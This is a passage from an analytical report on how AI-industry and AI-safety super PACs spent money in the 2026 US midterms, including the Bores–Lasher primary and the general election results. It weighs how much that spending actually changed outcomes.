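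Lasher won by only four percentage points, so if two voters in every hundred had switched from Lasher to Bores, the race would have been about tied. Think Big's $8.15 million, Bloomberg's $10 million and Nadler's endorsement could each plausibly have had an effect of that size, and the result alone is not enough to separate their effects. With five well-known candidates, it is also hard to tell who gained from the attacks, because a voter who turned against Bores might have chosen Schlossberg or Conway instead of Lasher.

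Calvin argued that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist, also told Nguyen that few people had known Bores before AI companies made him a target.

The order of events gives some support to the backlash explanation. A Public First Action poll in March put Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. By then, groups had spent more than three times as much attacking him as supporting him. The network's largest spending on his behalf came later, so it can't explain his rise to that point. But the poll came from a group that wanted Bores to win, and he could have become better known by campaigning. After March, the attacks, the support and the press coverage of both increased together,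 so nobody can say how much of his final 35% came from a backlash.

The race was a poor test of how Democratic voters felt about AI regulation, because both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act. NOTUS wrote that observers saw it as a likely indicator, but voters who wanted stricter rules could reasonably choose either candidate, and many probably decided on something else. According to Nguyen, residents whom The New Yorker informally canvassed were just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of their party.

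The effect on other politicians is even harder to judge. A state legislator considering an AI bill could see that Leading the Future spent $8 million against the sponsor of one, who then lost, but also that other groups spent more than twice as much defending him and that he rose from obscurity to a close second.

### Who paid for the "proxy war"

Many reports called the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune's headline on Brown and colleagues' article attributed the attacks to "OpenAI’s backers" but the $10 million spent to rescue Bores to Anthropic itself. Anthropic said it had barred the use of its own donations in elections, which would mean the money came from other donors.

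Andreessen Horowitz and its founders supplied most of Leading the Future's money. If the cost of its campaign against Bores is divided in proportion to donations, Greg and Anna Brockman paid for roughly $3 million of it, about a tenth of the $27.8 million that AI groups spent on the race.

People connected with Anthropic funded part of the campaign supporting Bores. Larsen is an investor in the company, one of its employees made the founding donation to Dream NYC, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues gave to a super PAC that passed money to Jobs and Democracy. By early June, Anthropic employees had also given $186,000 directly to Bores's campaign. But OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, which does not fit a description of the race as a contest between the two companies.

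Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates". The threats came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs.

Carson told Brown and colleagues that the race was a fight between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters. This describes the donors better than "Anthropic and OpenAI" does, but outsiders can check only part of it. Jobs and Democracy got most of its money from Public First Action, which does not name most of its donors, so the public does not know who paid for most of the largest campaign in the race.

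## What the spending achieved across the midterms

The New York primary drew more AI money than any other race, but the two networks also backed dozens of candidates elsewhere, nearly all of whom won their primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC. Twenty-five had won, two had not yet faced voters, and Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. The Public First network had spent in 11 races, and every candidate it supported had won except Alex Bores.

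### Why the win rates say little

Both networks could claim a success rate above 90%, but a win rate is evidence of influence only if the candidates might have lost without the help. If 26 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without the super PAC's help, about 25 of them would win on average, which matches Leading the Future's record in the primaries decided by July.

Several of its early winners were favourites of this kind. Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans endorsed by Trump, each won more than half the vote in their Texas primaries on 3 March, avoiding runoffs. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* presented this as a sign that their races had never been close. Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann. The wins still brought useful publicity. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*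 (2026) credited them in its headline to OpenAI, which says it gave the super PAC nothing.

Public First took more risks that night. All three of its Texas candidates went to runoffs. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee won narrowly after the network's Democratic arm spent $1.62 million supporting her. Of all the primaries the networks won, hers is probably the strongest case for money having decided the result, because the sum was large and the margin small. The July scorecard counts it the same as Gober's easy win.

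Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway. Backing safe candidates can inflate a group's win rate, as the crypto industry's record shows. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the safe races from the close ones and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

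Spending on safe seats can still make sense. Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the goal might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few friendly members can sometimes stop a bill. If so, outsiders would have to judge the benefit by how those members behave in office, not by their election victories.

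### Four candidates the networks supported

Jackson, a former congressman trying to return to the House, was the one clear failure among the primary candidates Leading the Future backed. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, reported spending $277,828 on him on 11 March and another $34,874 on 10 April, after he had lost, according to Transformer. In another Illinois primary, held the same day as Jackson's, the network spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, also a former member of Congress, who beat several opponents to her left (Fox News). The network's support therefore did not guarantee a win, and Bean may have won because of the money or because she was the stronger candidate.

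Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska, was one of the first two politicians the Public First network promoted in February. He won his primary and then a surprisingly hard general election against an independent, Dan Osborn, by 50.3% to 43.7%. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, put the network's spending on him at $274,485. The crypto-funded Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against Osborn, roughly 49 times as much, so if outside money saved Ricketts, it was almost certainly Fairshake's.

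Marsha Blackburn, the other politician promoted in February, was running for governor of Tennessee. The scorecards leave her out because federal filings don't cover races for state office. Her case is more useful for judging whether money changes politicians' positions. She helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, four months before Public First Action existed, so the group was rewarding a position she already held.

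*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, when he was already the Republican front-runner. WYSU called Florida a hotspot in the fight over state AI regulation. A governor can sign or veto the state laws that Leading the Future wants to limit, which would explain its interest. But a front-runner needs such help less than most candidates, and the pledge looks more like an attempt to gain a likely governor's goodwill than to get him elected.

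### How the supporters of safeguards came to spend more

By late June, groups that Transformer calls "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million and those it calls "pro-innovation" had spent $22 million, Rogelberg reported from Transformer's tracker. The tracker, which covers only AI super PACs, had shown the pro-innovation groups ahead in April, with $8.15 million to $3.56 million. In February, most reporters had expected Leading the Future to outspend its opponents easily.

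The Bores race accounts for the whole reversal. Excluding that race, the industry's side was still ahead in June, by about $14 million to less than $9 million.

The lead later broadened. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, gives Transformer's totals for 6 November as $44.4 million and $27.9 million. Without the New York money, the pro-safety groups led by roughly $25 million to $20 million.

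Public First accounted for only part of that growth. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC funded by tech workers and unions, spent money against candidates Leading the Future supported. A new group called Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million of spending in October. These two groups mainly attacked politicians they considered too close to the industry, most of them Republicans, whereas Public First tried to build support in both parties.

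Public records show that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also reported that Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, had said Conway regretted giving to the group. Their article appeared in Transformer, whose publisher receives funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

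### Mostly safe seats in the general election

After spending $50.7 million on the primaries, the two networks had put only $8.5 million into the general election by late October, and much of that went to candidates in little danger of losing. Sledge compared federal filings with independent ratings of each race and found that 5% of the networks' direct spending, about $3 million of $59 million, had gone to contested general election races.

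The change from the primaries was large, although direct spending does not include money that a network gives to other groups. In October, for example, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

Leading the Future could have spent much more. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left across its network, according to Sataua. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put its final general election spending at about $10 million and its remaining money at just over $20 million. Spending after 26 October was too small to explain the difference between the two balances, so they probably count different committees.

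Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A super PAC known for AI money could harm a candidate by supporting her, which is a good reason to stay out of close races. A group that wants allies in both parties has another reason, because a contested general election usually sets a Republican against a Democrat, and helping one party win control of Congress antagonizes the other. In a safe seat's primary, the group can gain an ally in either party without antagonizing the other.

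Leading the Future's choice of candidates also became harder to connect with its policy aims. Hashim and Irwin noted that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The lost bet in South Carolina

The network did spend heavily on one close race, for the South Carolina Senate seat that Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham. She said in an August debate that "We need to build data centers", when many other Republicans were avoiding the subject.

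Two of Leading the Future's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Sataua. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Using Transformer's data, Gage found a total of $3.2 million.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that a group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling [Graham's] campaign, so they get no regulations". Graham's opponents thought Leading the Future's support for her could be a reason to vote against her.

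A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed the two candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%. The data centre attack may have made the difference, but Democrats also took Republican Senate seats that year in Texas, where White lists no AI money, and in Kansas, where she lists only $81,000. A Republican could evidently lose in a conservative state without the AI industry spending millions of dollars on the race.

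### The results for both networks

The table covers the main general election races in which the two networks spent money directly and for which spending figures are available. The vote shares for Flint and Buckhout come from the morning after the election, before officials had finished counting.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
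| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
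| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Public First supported three other Democrats who won: Wiener in San Francisco, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Two more Republicans it supported, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, lost in Texas.

According to Gage's summary, Leading the Future "lost every competitive general-election race it entered". That is slightly too harsh, because its candidate Moskowitz won by only five points in a race that Sataua counted among the most competitive. The two networks backed opposing candidates in that race, and Moskowitz won with less than a third of the money that Public First spent on his opponent.

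A candidate's party predicted these results much better than AI money did. Of the 13 candidates named here, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Public First looks more successful than Leading the Future largely because more of its candidates in close races were Democrats.

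The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage credits with defeating 11 of 11 targets. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten different targets, and nine were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing does not explain his defeat, but one such race is not much evidence.

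### Separating AI money from crypto money

Some of the most widely quoted figures about the midterms combine the crypto and AI industries. White's headline total of $250 million consists of about $170 million from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups. The morning after the election, she wrote that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, but three of those nine involved only crypto money. One of the three was the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to help Husted keep his seat against Sherrod Brown. That race accounts for most of the $74.7 million that White found on the losing side.

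White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if it was rated a toss-up or as leaning to one party. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, the ratings date from late October and come from the Cook Political Report, an independent election forecaster. The definition is reasonable because it uses ratings made before the vote, so White did not decide afterwards which races had been close.

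Her race-by-race list allows the AI money to be counted separately. In the twelve races, groups friendly to the industry had spent about $6.7 million on losing candidates and nothing on winning ones. The $6.7 million includes about $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside Leading the Future's network, which supported losing Republicans in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas. Groups favouring safeguards had spent about $2.5 million on the winning side and $1 million on the losing side.

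The AI industry's side therefore did as badly in close races as White's headline suggests, but with a tenth of the money. The amount it lost was small compared with what the two networks had spent on a single primary in Manhattan.

### How each side explained the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Its co-founder Brad Carson added, "We showed our might." The first claim has some support, since Leading the Future lost its biggest general election bet and the new Congress will have more Democrats, who are generally more sceptical of the industry. Carson's claim is harder to accept, because Public First's largest investment, in Bores, failed and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The network wanted champions for AI safeguards in both parties, but the election produced few new Republican ones.

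Leading the Future defended itself mostly by asking for more time. In a statement that Gage quotes, it called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and predicted that the 2028 election would show who was serious. In April, when its candidates were winning, Zac Moffatt had told Fox News that they would "help deliver real results". The members it supported in safe seats may serve for many years, and the group still has money for the next election. But it had promised to oppose politicians who wanted to slow AI down, and the only candidate it spent money to defeat lost to someone with much the same views.

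According to Stan, even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White argued that the losses would weaken the industries' influence because much of it came from fear. Her evidence is strongest for crypto, whose super PAC took credit for ending Brown's career in 2024, because he later returned. The evidence is weaker for Leading the Future, which never had a comparable victory that could be reversed.

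Chow (2026) wrote in the TIME article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to AI data centres helped Democrats win, while well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. The best evidence for this is that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Because these measures were directly about data centres, party loyalty and candidate quality mattered less than in a race for Congress. The results probably overstate national opposition, however, because opponents are more likely to get a measure on the ballot where many people already object.

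The evidence from congressional races is weaker. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cautioned that it was unclear how much AI had affected these races, because more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation and would benefit from a stronger claim. In June, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

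Voters who are angry about data centres also do not necessarily support the laws that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill may have no opinion about whether a developer should publish its safety tests.

### What would show that money mattered

Good evidence that advertising changed a result would come from comparing a candidate with others who faced similar voters without the same spending. In South Carolina, for instance, researchers could compare Graham's share of the vote with those of other Republicans on the ballot. If she ran well behind them, especially in areas with planned data centres, the attack on her AI support probably hurt her. If she did about as well as they did, the national swing better explains her result.

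Polls taken before and after an advertising campaign can also help show what the spending achieved, particularly if the advertisements ran in only part of a district. The tied October poll cannot show this for Graham, because both sides were already advertising and four-point polling errors are common.

It is harder to show that money changed a politician's position, because groups usually support people who already agree with them. If members who received Leading the Future's money later vote for preemption more often than other members, that may only show that the group chose members who already favored it. The evidence would be stronger if members changed position after receiving the money and similar members who received nothing did not. Moran would be an interesting case if he stopped supporting the Kill Switch Act.

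There is little public evidence so far that Leading the Future's threats worked. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies after winning his primary. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He kept campaigning on the issue, criticised AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate in June, according to Axios. Sledge observed that general-election candidates were competing to look tougher on AI, when a successful threat should have made them avoid the subject.

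Some effects would not be publicly visible, such as a bill that a nervous legislator never introduced. The crypto industry's experience suggests that campaign spending can also influence legislation after an election. Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, after Fairshake's 2024 campaign. The first comparable test for AI will come when the new Congress votes on preemption and on the power to block dangerous models.
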